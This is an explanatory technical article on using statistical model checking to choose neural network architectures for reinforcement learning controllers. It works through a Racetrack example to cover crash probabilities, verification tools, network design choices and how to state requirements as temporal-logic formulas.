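# Statistical model checking for choosing neural network architectures in reinforcement learning controllers

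## Learned controllers, network architectures and the tools that check them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and changes to collect more reward over time. When it steers a vehicle, a robot or an industrial process, engineers call it a controller. Researchers often call it a policy, which is a function that maps what the system observes to the action it takes. This function is now usually a neural network, and someone must choose the network's architecture before training starts. The architecture consists of the network's layers and their width, its activation functions, any memory, and its inputs and outputs.

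Engineers usually compare the trained networks by the reward each one collects in training. They can also use statistical model checking (SMC), running each trained network many times in a model or simulator and counting the runs that meet a stated requirement. They use this count to estimate the probability that a run meets the requirement, with a stated statistical error.

### A vehicle on a slippery track

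Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game played on a grid, and AI researchers later adopted it as a benchmark. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which a vehicle starts at rest and must reach a goal line without leaving the grid or touching a wall. At each step the controller picks one of nine accelerations, which change each component of the velocity by −1, 0 or 1. The model adds the acceleration to the velocity and the new velocity to the position. The road is slippery, so with 20% probability the acceleration fails and the vehicle keeps its old velocity.

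Suppose the vehicle is at cell (4, 7) with velocity (2, 0), and the controller picks the acceleration (−1, 1). With probability 0.8 the new velocity is (1, 1) and the vehicle lands on (5, 8). With probability 0.2 it keeps its old velocity and moves to (6, 7). If (6, 7) is a wall, the decision carries a 20% risk of a crash, which a controller that had braked a step earlier might have avoided.

Such a model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state s₀, and a function T that assigns to each state s and each action a available there a probability distribution T(s, a) over next states. In Racetrack, a state holds the position, the velocity and two flags, one for "crashed" and one for "goal reached". A controller π chooses an action π(s) in each state s, so the next state follows the distribution T(s, π(s)) and the result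 is a Markov chain. This also holds for a controller with memory if the state includes the history it remembers. The probability of a crash depends on the controller, so it is a single number for the Markov chain but not for the MDP.

A requirement is a precise statement about one run, meaning one simulated episode from start to finish. Gros and colleagues checked two requirements. The first describes failure, where the vehicle eventually crashes. The second describes success, where the vehicle reaches the goal without crashing first. Avoiding a crash is not enough for success, since a parked vehicle never reaches the goal.

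Training works with a different quantity, the return. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards after each step, the return from the start is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gros and colleagues set γ to 0.99, gave 100 for reaching the goal, and gave a penalty somewhere between −20 and −50 for a crash. A goal reached on the 20th step is then worth 82.6, and on the 40th step 67.6. Their networks learned by deep Q-learning: the network estimates the expected return of every action in the current state, the controller takes the action with the highest estimate, and training nudges the estimates towards the rewards that the vehicle collects.

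### One architecture, many trained networks

Gros and colleagues tried a range of designs and settled on a small network. It takes 15 inputs: position, velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal. It has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and nine outputs, one for each acceleration. Every neuron applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. These choices define the architecture, and training then sets the network's 5,769 weights and biases.

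Training involves random initial weights, random slips of the vehicle and random exploratory moves. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, so training the same architecture with a different seed produces a different network. The result also depends on the training set-up. On a ring-shaped map, Gros and colleagues trained one controller from the starting line only and another from random points all over the track. The first happened to find the goal by the bottom route and never learned to drive the top half of the ring. An engineer who saw only that controller might have wrongly blamed the network's size.

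The architecture alone therefore does not identify a trained network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends saving the full configuration, exact code version, seed and environment version for every training run, and says that a plot without these data is not a reproducible result.

### Why a high return is no proof of safety

The designer of the vehicle wants a bound on the probability of a crash, but training maximises an average of hand-tuned rewards, which can favour a controller that crashes more often. For example, a fast controller might reach the goal on step 20 in 90% of runs and crash on step 10 in the rest, while a careful one always reaches the goal on step 40. Even with the heaviest penalty in the range above, −50, the fast controller's expected return is 69.8, higher than the careful one's 67.6.

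Gros and colleagues found that with higher crash penalties their networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with lower ones to crash quickly. They chose values that worked well for learning, so the values do not measure how bad a crash is.

One could instead give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, with no discount. The expected return would then equal the probability of success. But this reward gives the learner almost no information until it first reaches the goal by chance, which took about 17,000 episodes for the controller trained from the starting line in the ring experiment. The expected return would also still be a single average over all starting points.

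That last defect shows up in the Racetrack results. For each of three maps, Gros and colleagues took the network with the highest return and estimated its crash probability from every cell of the track. Each estimate had less than a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01. On the smallest map, most crash probabilities were below 0.1, but on the other two the network crashed more than half the time from significant parts of the track. On one of these maps they also compared the same training process after 70,000 and 90,000 episodes. The return and the overall probability of reaching the goal had both risen slightly, but in an area near the start the probability of reaching the goal had fallen below 0.25, a drop that the learning curve did not show.

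### Three kinds of tool

SMC needs only a way to generate runs and query the network for its next action. It never stores the state space. When Gros and colleagues refined the grid of one map until its MDP grew from millions of states to almost 150 million, the number of runs for each starting cell barely rose, though each run took longer. SMC's results are subject to statistical error, and very rare failures can require an enormous number of runs. The results also hold only for the conditions that the simulator samples. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) point out in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* that the conclusions of simulation-based checks in general depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover the real ones.

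Probabilistic model checking computes the probability numerically from the whole state space, without sampling. It gives the crash probability of one trained network when applied to the Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Gross and Spieker, describes such a method, which takes an MDP, a trained controller and a logical formula for the requirement, and works for any number of layers or neurons. The same technique gives the best probability any controller could achieve when applied to the MDP with the choice of action still open. Gros and colleagues compared their network with this optimum when they raised the chance of a slip to 50%. The network matched it only near the goal line, so the shortfall elsewhere was due to the network rather than the road. The number of states limits the technique, because it multiplies with every variable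 added to the model.

Neural network verification checks the network alone. The user specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that every input in the region meets the condition, or to find one that does not. For Racetrack, one might ask whether the network ever accelerates towards a wall one cell ahead. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, describe two families of method. Constraint solvers give exact answers, but they must treat each ReLU as two linear cases. The Racetrack network has 128 hidden neurons, which gives up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Abstraction methods pass intervals of values through the network instead. They are much quicker, but their bounds are sometimes too wide to give a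 verdict. Both kinds of method prove properties of a single decision, but a controller makes a long sequence of decisions, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next.

| Tool | What it needs | What it returns | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model checking | A model or simulator that can produce runs; the network as a black box | An estimate of the requirement's probability, or a yes/no verdict on a threshold, with a stated error | Rare failures; the realism of the simulated conditions |
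| Probabilistic model checking | A formal model whose whole state space fits in memory; the network as a black box | The probability itself, up to numerical precision; for the open MDP, the best achievable value | The number of states |
| Neural network verification | The weights; a region of inputs; a condition on the outputs | A proof or a counterexample, and sometimes no verdict | The size and type of the network; repeated decisions |

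The "black box" entries matter most for comparing architectures. SMC can test a small network, a large one and one with memory by exactly the same procedure, so a difference in the results reflects a difference in behaviour. With a network verifier, a large network may get a worse result only because the solver ran out of time.

### Where statistical model checking came from

SMC predates its use on neural networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) treats verification as a hypothesis test that decides whether a requirement holds with at least a given probability θ. The procedure samples runs until the evidence suffices, and two parameters limit the chances of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one. Either verdict is acceptable if the true probability lies within a narrow band around θ, whose width the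 user sets.

A French group approached the problem through estimation; Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008) date the start of their work on it to 2001. In *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) fixed the number of runs in advance from the desired error and confidence, and kept only one run in memory at a time. They compared their tool with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, on a dining philosophers protocol, in which philosophers at a table share forks. With 10 philosophers, PRISM took 12 seconds and their tool took 125. With 25 philosophers and about 10²⁴ states, PRISM took 2,470 seconds and their tool took 531. With 30, PRISM ran out of memory, while their tool finished in 823 seconds. The name "statistical model checking" appears in the title of another 2004 paper, *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*.

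Work on the statistical verification of neural controllers began around 2020. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) cites an April 2020 paper on the statistical verification of learning-based systems. The publication list in Klauck (2022), *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, dates the first paper on deep statistical model checking (DSMC) to June 2020. DSMC applies SMC to the Markov chain that results when a neural network chooses the actions in an MDP, as in the Racetrack study.

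*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) followed within weeks with an early comparison of network sizes. It measured how closely the settling times of neural controllers matched those of a conventional controller that plans with a model. The test statistic for the mismatch fell from 0.98 with 30 neurons per layer to 0.31 with 45, then showed no further improvement, at 0.31 with 60 and 0.35 with 300.

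Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that the first DSMC tools required a formal model of the task. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, have since brought the method to Gymnasium, the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, so it can be used with an ordinary simulator. Curcio and colleagues put SMC inside the training loop. Whenever sampling finds a failure, they add the failed scenario to the training set and resume training. They ran the resulting controllers on a physical cart-pole and a quadrotor.

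### Two questions to keep apart

An engineer may use a table of estimated crash probabilities to choose which trained network to deploy, or which architecture to train from scratch after the track, vehicle or reward changes. The engineer can reach opposite conclusions about the architectures from the same table, depending on which decision it is used for.

If two architectures are each trained with five seeds, the first might produce networks that crash in 1%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 40% of runs, while all five networks of the second crash in 4%. An engineer choosing a network to deploy can take one of the 1% networks. For future training, an engineer who can train only one network should prefer the second architecture, because about two in five networks from the first seem to turn out bad. If the engineer can train five networks and check each with SMC, the first might well be preferable, since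 at that rate all five would be bad only about once in a hundred attempts. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the rate, however.

The questions also require different data. Deciding whether to deploy a fixed network requires simulated runs of that network, and more runs make the estimate more precise. Choosing an architecture requires multiple training runs, because even a million further episodes of one network would not show how a network trained from another seed would perform. The 2020 figures for 45 and 300 neurons per layer have the same limitation, since they describe particular trained networks. Gros and colleagues encountered this problem in their scaling study. They trained five networks for every map size because networks with similar returns still differed in quality from one part of the track to another, which they considered unavoidable.

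## Which network architectures to put in the comparison

Judging an architecture takes several training runs, so an engineer can compare only a few of the many possible designs. Published experiments help narrow the choice, though nearly all of them measure return rather than the probability of a crash.

Most of these experiments use actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The policy network (actor) picks the actions, and the value network (critic) estimates the expected return. Training uses these estimates to improve the policy network. Only the policy network has to run in the finished vehicle, so only its size affects running time and later proofs. Of the two actor-critic methods that recur below, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from fresh runs of the current policy network and then discards them, while soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience and reuses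 it. Deep Q-learning, which produced the Racetrack controllers, has no separate policy network, so the vehicle runs the value network instead.

### Counting the parameters

A fully connected layer with n inputs and m neurons has n × m weights and m biases. For the Racetrack network this gives:

- first hidden layer: 15 × 64 + 64 = 1,024
- second hidden layer: 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160
- output layer: 64 × 9 + 9 = 585

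A network with two hidden layers of width 64 has 5,769 parameters. With the same inputs and outputs, a network with L hidden layers of width w has (L − 1)(w² + w) + 25w + 9 parameters. Because of the w² term, doubling the width to 128 multiplies the total by 3.4, while adding a third layer of 64 multiplies it by 1.7.

| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
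| none | 0 | 144 | 0.6 KB |
| 1 × 64 | 64 | 1,609 | 6 KB |
| 2 × 32 | 64 | 1,865 | 7 KB |
| 2 × 64 | 128 | 5,769 | 23 KB |
| 3 × 64 | 192 | 9,929 | 40 KB |
| 2 × 128 | 256 | 19,721 | 79 KB |
| 2 × 256 | 512 | 72,201 | 289 KB |

Each decision takes about one multiplication per weight, so on a simple processor the running time grows roughly with the parameter count. Memory can be a tighter limit than running time. The Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor used as an example in *Efficiently Learning Small Policies for Locomotion and Manipulation* (2022), has 192 KB of working memory, too little for the weights of the 2 × 256 network. The difficulty of an exact proof depends more on the number of hidden neurons than on the parameter count, because each ReLU has two linear cases.

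### Width

A wider layer computes more features of the situation at once, so the controller can draw finer distinctions. If the layers are too narrow, no setting of the weights gives a good policy, but training can become less stable if they are too wide.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated walking and running robots. They sorted more than 50 design choices into groups, drew random combinations within each group and kept all other choices at a competitive baseline. They trained each combination three times, for one or two million steps per run. They scored each run by its average return over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, and each combination by the median score of its three runs. To judge a single option, such as a width of 64, they took the 95th percentile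 of the scores of all combinations containing it. This is roughly the score an engineer could expect from the best of 20 random attempts at tuning the other choices in the group.

The best width for the policy network varied from task to task, and a network that was too narrow or too wide could earn much less return. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best policy networks had only 16 to 32 neurons per layer. Widening the value network never seemed to hurt.

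Wider networks can still perform worse in newer experiments. *Policy as Data* (2026) compares PPO with two layers of 64 units and two layers of 128 units on simulated robots of the same family, with ten seeds each. At the default learning rate (training step size) of 0.0003, the wider version often did worse, and lowering the rate to 0.0002 recovered part of the lost performance. A comparison that trains every width at one learning rate may therefore measure the effect of the learning rate as much as the effect of width.

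On control tasks with few inputs, network size can matter very little. In *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization*, Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova (2026) trained a four-legged robot with eight inputs and eight outputs. They tried zero to two hidden layers and widths from 1 to 128, with ten repeats of each. When the reward was speed, the best network from an evolutionary training method had two hidden layers of 8 neurons and 216 parameters, while the best from PPO had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10,065 parameters. Their performance differed by 3%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the training method also changed and the PPO parameter count includes the value network. But within PPO alone, when the reward was for walking steadily at a set speed, the larger networks performed worse than the smaller ones.

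### Depth

Each layer works on the features the previous layer computed, so a deep network can represent some complicated policies with fewer neurons than a shallow one. A deep network is also harder to train, because the corrections have to pass back through every layer. Layers run one after another, so depth adds delay even on parallel hardware. In a proof by abstraction, each layer starts from the previous layer's imprecise bounds and usually makes them looser.

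Andrychowicz and colleagues found that two hidden layers worked well on all five of their tasks. In *Deep vs Shallow Reinforcement Learning for low-dimensional continuous control tasks*, Arnaoutis (2019) found that either one hidden layer or several could suffice for a pendulum, a magnetic positioning rig and a hopping robot, but that with either design there could be many bad training runs for each good one.

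Harder tasks can need a third layer. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two layers were too few for a robot arm, even at a width of 256. Three layers of 256 were enough when the network commanded relative movements, and neither a fourth layer nor a width of 512 helped. When it commanded absolute positions, a fourth layer helped slightly.

Some of the apparent benefit of depth is only faster learning. *Path Integral Value Matching for Linear Quadratic Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) compares networks with three, five and seven hidden layers on a linear control problem with random disturbances. The deeper networks also had wider middle layers. After 3,000 training iterations, the seven-layer network had about half the control error of the three-layer one, so an engineer who stopped training then would have picked the largest network. By 9,000 iterations,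 the gap between those two had almost closed, at 0.000089 against 0.000094, and the five-layer network had the lowest error, at 0.000082.

### Normalisation and residual connections

Plain networks often perform worse as they grow. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used SAC on three simulated humanoid tasks and increased the networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. Returns fell with plain networks but kept rising with their own design, also called SimBa.

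SimBa first rescales every input to mean 0 and variance 1, using averages gathered during training. It then passes the result through a stack of blocks, each of which computes

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + F(LayerNorm(xₖ))

where xₖ is the vector that enters block k and F is a small plain network. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales the values within one vector to a common mean and variance. The "xₖ +" is the residual connection, which lets a block pass its input on unchanged unless F has something to add. A last layer normalisation precedes the output. On a set of hard humanoid and dog tasks, residual connections alone raised the average return by 50 points, layer normalisation alone by 150, and the full design by 550.

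These gains came mainly from the value network. Enlarging it generally helped, and width helped more than depth, but enlarging the policy network tended to lower the return. The advantage over plain networks also grew with the number of inputs, so a controller with 15 inputs may gain little. SimBa's successor, SimbaV2, also keeps the weights at a fixed length. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean normalised return of 0.848 for SimbaV2 over 57 tasks, against 0.818 for the most compute-intensive version of SimBa. In August 2026, *V-Simba* extended the approach to image inputs and *Momba* extended it to tasks with several objectives.

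Very deep networks rely on the same two devices. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) combines them with contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the value network learns to identify which future states belong to the same run as a given state and action. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time spent near the goal by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks and by more than 50 on humanoid tasks. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, for example at 8 layers in one maze and at 64 in another. Networks with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed networks with 4 layers of 2,048 units in all three tasks where the paper compared them.

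This result does not hold for every training method. Wang and colleagues found that SAC and a similar standard method did not improve, or got worse, with more than four layers. Better training can also replace depth. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), a 2-layer network trained by contrastive learning on chunks of three actions matched a 16-layer one on a hard maze task.

Input normalisation is easy to justify. Andrychowicz and colleagues found it crucial on four of their five tasks, and it adds no running time, because its statistics are fixed after training and an engineer can merge the rescaling into the first layer's weights. Layer normalisation adds a little running time and makes the network harder to verify. It divides by a quantity that changes with every input, and a verifier built for linear layers and ReLUs cannot represent that division exactly. Residual connections are much easier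 to verify because they only add two vectors, although some tools support only a plain chain of layers.

### Activation function

A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, while a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) network computes a smooth one and keeps every hidden value between −1 and 1. Either can approximate any reasonable policy if the network is large enough. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' study, tanh did best and ReLU worst, and they recommend tanh for networks that are not too deep. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) still uses tanh, in a controller with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs.

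ReLU takes less computation than tanh, since it only compares a number with zero. It also suits exact proof, because two linear cases describe it completely, whereas a verifier has to approximate the tanh curve with upper and lower bounds. An engineer who plans an exact proof might reasonably start with ReLU and add a tanh candidate only if training is unstable.

### Input features and memory

The inputs determine which situations a controller can distinguish. Even redundant inputs can reduce what the network has to learn. On a fixed Racetrack map, the position already determines the distance to every wall, but without the eight distance inputs the network would have to store the map in its weights. Each extra input adds only 64 weights to the Racetrack network, plus the time to compute the feature. However, each is also another signal that can differ between simulator and reality, a concern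 Godin-Dubois and colleagues raise about a standard benchmark robot that has the same number of motors as theirs but 105 inputs.

Redundant inputs complicate a proof. A verifier that treats the 15 inputs as independent will include impossible states, such as a vehicle right beside a wall with a measured distance of ten cells, and may report a failure that could never occur. The engineer has to either describe how the inputs depend on one another or accept false alarms.

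Memory helps when the current observation leaves out information needed for the decision, such as an object's speed when the sensor reports only its position. The simplest way to add memory is to give the network several recent observations at once. With four observations, the Racetrack network would have 60 inputs and 8,649 parameters. A recurrent network instead feeds its own earlier outputs back in, which adds 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for a simple layer of 64 neurons. It can use a longer history but is harder to train, because the corrections must also pass back through earlier time steps.

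Memory makes a controller harder to check exhaustively, because the remembered history multiplies the number of states. *RAPTOR* (2025) gives a good reason to accept that difficulty. Its recurrent controller adapts to quadrotors absent from its training, while earlier neural controllers suited a single quadrotor and needed full retraining for another. Racetrack does not need memory, because the controller receives the position and velocity.

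### Form of the output

The Racetrack controller picks the action with the largest output. This works for a short list of actions, and a verifier only has to compare the outputs. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the policy network usually outputs the mean of a normal distribution. Training samples actions from this distribution to explore, and the finished controller usually uses the mean as its action.

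Such actions must be limited, either by clipping them to the allowed range or by passing them through tanh. Andrychowicz and colleagues found tanh slightly better overall and 30% better on HalfCheetah, though they suspect that it helped mostly by making the first actions smaller. Starting the last policy layer with very small weights improved the return on Humanoid by 66% on its own. This doesn't add running time or make proofs harder, so every candidate should start this way to keep a design from losing only because of poor initial weights.

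### Shared or separate policy and value networks

The policy and value networks can share their first layers, which saves computation during training. Sharing barely changes which policies are possible, but it means that two objectives train the same weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that separate networks did better on four of their five tasks. Separate networks also let the engineer combine a small policy network with a large value network. The drone-racing controller in *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics* (2022), for example, has 128 neurons per layer in the policy network and 512 in the value network.

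Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues (2021) found in *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* that the policy network can be much smaller than the value network. They began with a toy problem that a single neuron can solve. Training never found the solution when the value network also had one neuron, but found it consistently when the value network had two layers of 16. On a range of control tasks and simple games, they then looked for the smallest policy network whose return, averaged over six seeds, stayed within 10% of a target. On average, it had 77% fewer weights than a policy network as large as the value network. Two layers of 4 neurons were enough to swing up a pendulum with three of the four training methods.

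Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) got a less encouraging result with SAC in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*. They kept the value networks at 256 neurons per layer and shrank the policy network to 128, 32 and 8. Over ten seeds, the return fell clearly on every task. A full-size policy network also did badly when trained on data that a small one had collected, and the smallest network generally improved when trained on data from a full-size one. Much of the drop in return therefore came from poor exploration. SAC uses the lower of two value estimates, which made training with small policy networks too pessimistic. Using the mean or the higher estimate instead recovered much of the return.

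A small network that fails after ordinary training may still be able to represent a good policy. Evidence on tiny policy networks is a poor guide for deep Q-learning, because the network in the vehicle also has to estimate returns, which seems to take more capacity.

### Automated architecture search

Architecture search can also run automatically. The engineer defines a search space (the permitted designs), a search strategy that decides which designs to try, and a score. The strategy may use reinforcement learning, as *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes, but using reinforcement learning to search is different from searching for the architecture of a reinforcement learning controller. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search with Performance Prediction* (2021), a learning program assembles a network piece by piece and receives the trained network's accuracy on held-out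 data as its reward.

Controllers are usually scored by return. In a simple example, Mysore and colleagues search over nine network sizes by repeatedly halving the range, using a return threshold to decide which half to keep. Halving assumes that a larger network never does worse, which the PPO experiments above contradict, so the search can miss a good size.

More elaborate strategies save training time by ranking candidates on a quick proxy for their real performance. *Optimizing the Neural Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) tests two of them, ENAS and SPOS, on Atari games. On Breakout, in one of the two search spaces, architectures chosen at random had an average total reward of 106 (spread 94), compared with 91 (spread 64) for ENAS and 181 (spread 73) for SPOS. ENAS did no better than random choice, and the spreads are so wide that even SPOS's lead is uncertain. The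 method in the 2022 work on small robot policies produces thousands of networks of different sizes using about as much experience as it takes to train one, and some small ones reach up to 90% of peak performance.

An engineer could score each candidate architecture by an SMC estimate of the probability that its controller meets the requirement. Each candidate would then need many simulation runs on top of its training. Searching by return first and applying SMC only to the candidates with the highest return takes less computation, but the first stage may discard the safest design.

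### Drawing up the list

For a task with few inputs, a reasonable list starts from two hidden layers of 64 and varies it a little:

1. Choose the inputs and the form of the output from the task, normalise the inputs, and add memory only if the current observation leaves out something important.
2. Include a network half as wide, one twice as wide and one with a third layer. For Racetrack the four candidates have 1,865, 5,769, 9,929 and 19,721 parameters.
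3. If the method has a separate value network, make it wide and keep it the same for every candidate.
4. Tune the learning rate for each candidate with the same budget.
5. Train and check the smallest candidate first.

An engineer who needs one controller to deploy can stop at the first candidate that meets the requirement, but one who is choosing an architecture for future training has to check every candidate.

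It makes sense to start with small networks because they take less compute to run, their properties are easier to prove, and they often lose little return on low-dimensional tasks. If the project must end with an exhaustive check, a large network that no tool can check is of no use, even if it performs best in the comparison.

The main objection is that a small network may fail for reasons unrelated to its size. Before dropping it, the engineer should retrain it with less pessimistic value estimates or on data from a larger network. The jumps in Wang and colleagues' results also call for caution, since every network on a short list could be too small to learn the task. If all four fail, it is worth training one much larger network before concluding that the task or the reward is at fault.

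## Stating the requirement and connecting the network to a model or simulator

Before checking any candidate network, the engineer has to restate a goal such as "the vehicle should get round the track safely" as a requirement that each simulated run either meets or fails. The engineer also has to connect the trained network to a formal model or an ordinary simulator that generates the runs.

### From a wish to a formula

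A run is a sequence of states, and in each state basic facts such as "crashed" and "goal" are true or false. Temporal logic combines these facts into statements about the whole run. The formula F crashed ("eventually crashed") is true of a run if "crashed" is true in at least one of its states. The formula ¬crashed U goal ("not crashed until goal") is true if "goal" is true in some state and "crashed" is false in every earlier state. Gros and colleagues used these two formulas for Racetrack. A navigation task in PRISM's benchmark suite uses the same "until" operator to express reaching the other side without crashing.

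Neither formula has a time limit, but every simulation has to stop. Gros and colleagues stopped each run after 10,000 steps. If the vehicle is still driving at that point, the engineer must decide how to count the run. Klauck describes an option that treats it as never reaching the goal. This is cautious when estimating the probability of success, because it can only lower the estimate. When estimating the probability of a crash, a cut-off can make the controller look safer than it is. For example, a vehicle that keeps circling with a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing at each step will eventually crash with probability 1, but only 9.5% of runs crash within 10,000 steps.

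A step-bounded formula avoids the problem by including the limit in the requirement. F≤k crashed means "crashes within k steps", and ¬crashed U≤k goal means "reaches the goal within k steps without crashing first". The first k steps of any run determine whether each formula holds. The engineer can take k from the task, for example from the time allowed for a delivery.

If a requirement concerns an amount, such as time or energy, the engineer assigns a value to each step and estimates the expected total. Probabilistic model checkers usually treat the expected total for reaching the goal as infinite if there is any chance of never reaching it. A plain average over simulated runs can instead be too low, because a vehicle that crashes on step 3 counts as having taken only three steps. In the PyDSMC study, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues measured the total penalty that a simulated four-legged robot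 collects for using too much torque. The episode ends early if the robot's body gets too high or too low, so a robot that fell over at once would receive a very small penalty. The estimate therefore needs a rule for failed runs, such as assigning each one the total for a full-length run.

### Why one requirement is not enough

Measuring both the probability of success and the probability of a crash tells an engineer more than measuring either alone. A parked vehicle never crashes, so it would rank first if only crashes were measured. The success probability would reveal that it never reaches the goal, but not how a controller's unsuccessful runs ended. If a controller succeeds in 90% of runs, the other 10% could all be crashes or all be vehicles that stopped halfway, and these problems need different fixes. In Racetrack, each run crashes, reaches the goal or does neither, so any two of the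 three probabilities determine the third.

Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues found a controller of this kind in Minigrid, where it has to cross a grid with three moving obstacles. Its estimated collision probability was 0, but it reached the goal in only 49% of runs. The average run lasted 112 steps, and they concluded that the controller often stands still until time runs out. The measured mean return of 0.25 fits this explanation. If the limit is 144 steps, the number in the task's reward formula, and 51% of runs last that long, the successful runs must average about 79 steps. The formula then gives a mean return of 0.25 across all runs.

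| Requirement | Formula or quantity | A poor controller that can still do well on it |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | not F crashed | One that parks |
| Safe arrival | ¬crashed U goal | One that takes thousands of steps |
| Safe arrival by a deadline | ¬crashed U≤k goal | One that takes needless risks, if k is very small |
| Low cost | Expected total of steps or energy | One that crashes at once, if failed runs count as cheap |

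A complete requirement also needs thresholds and starting states. For Racetrack, it might be: "From every cell of the starting line, at velocity 0, the vehicle crashes with probability at most 0.01 and reaches the goal within 100 steps with probability at least 0.95." The engineer should choose these numbers before seeing any results, because a different step limit can reverse the ranking of two controllers.

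### The Racetrack model and its collision check

The vehicle's position is (x, y) and its velocity is (dx, dy). A fixed array marks each cell of the map as free, start, goal or wall, and maps differ only in this array.

At each step the chosen acceleration changes the velocity with probability 0.8, and the vehicle then moves by the resulting velocity.

The collision check looks at the whole move, so that the vehicle cannot jump over a wall. Landing outside the grid counts as a crash. Otherwise the check divides the straight line from the old cell to the new one into n equal parts, where n is the larger of |dx| and |dy| after the update. Point i on this line, for i from 1 to n, is

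(x + i·dx/n, y + i·dy/n)

rounded to the nearest cell. The first wall or goal cell on the line ends the run, and if there is none the vehicle drives on.

Small decisions in such a model matter. Gros and colleagues report that earlier versions of Racetrack always used the horizontal speed for n. At velocity (1, 3), the model would then check only the landing cell, and the vehicle could drive through a wall in either of the two cells before it. This would have made every candidate's crash estimate too low.

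This small track, invented for illustration, is simple enough to work through by hand. A # marks a wall, G a goal cell, a dot a free cell and V the vehicle. Halves round up.

```
row 2   #  #  #  #  G  G  #
row 1   .  V  .  .  .  .  #
row 0   #  #  #  #  #  #  #
col     0  1  2  3  4  5  6
```

The vehicle is at (1, 1) with velocity (2, 0). A bold controller drives as follows:

1. It picks (0, 0). A slip makes no difference, so the vehicle moves to (3, 1) and keeps velocity (2, 0).
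2. It picks (−1, 1). With probability 0.8 the velocity becomes (1, 1) and the vehicle lands on the goal cell (4, 2). With probability 0.2 it slides on to (5, 1) at velocity (2, 0).
3. From (5, 1) no choice can help. The horizontal velocity is still at least 1 after braking, so the vehicle hits the wall in column 6.

It succeeds with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.2.

A careful controller brakes first, with (−1, 0). If that works, the vehicle reaches (2, 1) at velocity (1, 0) and coasts to (3, 1). It then has three chances to turn up into the goal, from columns 3, 4 and 5, and crashes only if all three attempts slip, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If the first braking attempt slips, the vehicle is at (3, 1) with velocity (2, 0), where the bold controller was, and succeeds with probability 0.8. The total probability of success is 0.8 × 0.992 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.9536.

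| Deadline k | Bold controller | Careful controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 steps | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 steps | 0.80 | 0.928 |
| 5 steps or more | 0.80 | 0.9536 |

With a deadline of two steps the bold controller is far better, and from four steps on the careful one is.

### Turning the network into part of the model

In deep statistical model checking, the trained network makes these choices. Gros, Hermanns, Hoffmann, Klauck and Steinmetz introduced the construction in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020) and extended the work in 2022. It has four steps:

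1. Start from the MDP with its transition function T, and write A(s) for the actions available in state s.
2. Treat the network as an oracle π, a function that returns an action for every state.
3. Add one new state, ‡, and one new action, †. The action † is available everywhere and always leads to ‡, and no other action is available in ‡.
4. In each state s, use the action π(s) if it belongs to A(s). Otherwise use †.

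Every state now has exactly one action, so the result is a Markov chain. From s, the next state is drawn from T(s, π(s)) if π(s) is available; otherwise, it is ‡ with probability 1.

The extra state is necessary because an ordinary output layer can give its highest value to an action that is currently impossible. For example, a lift controller might choose to open the doors between two floors. Gros and colleagues call this stalling. They wanted to count it as a defect of the network, so they did not use the simplest remedy, which is to take the highest-ranked available action.

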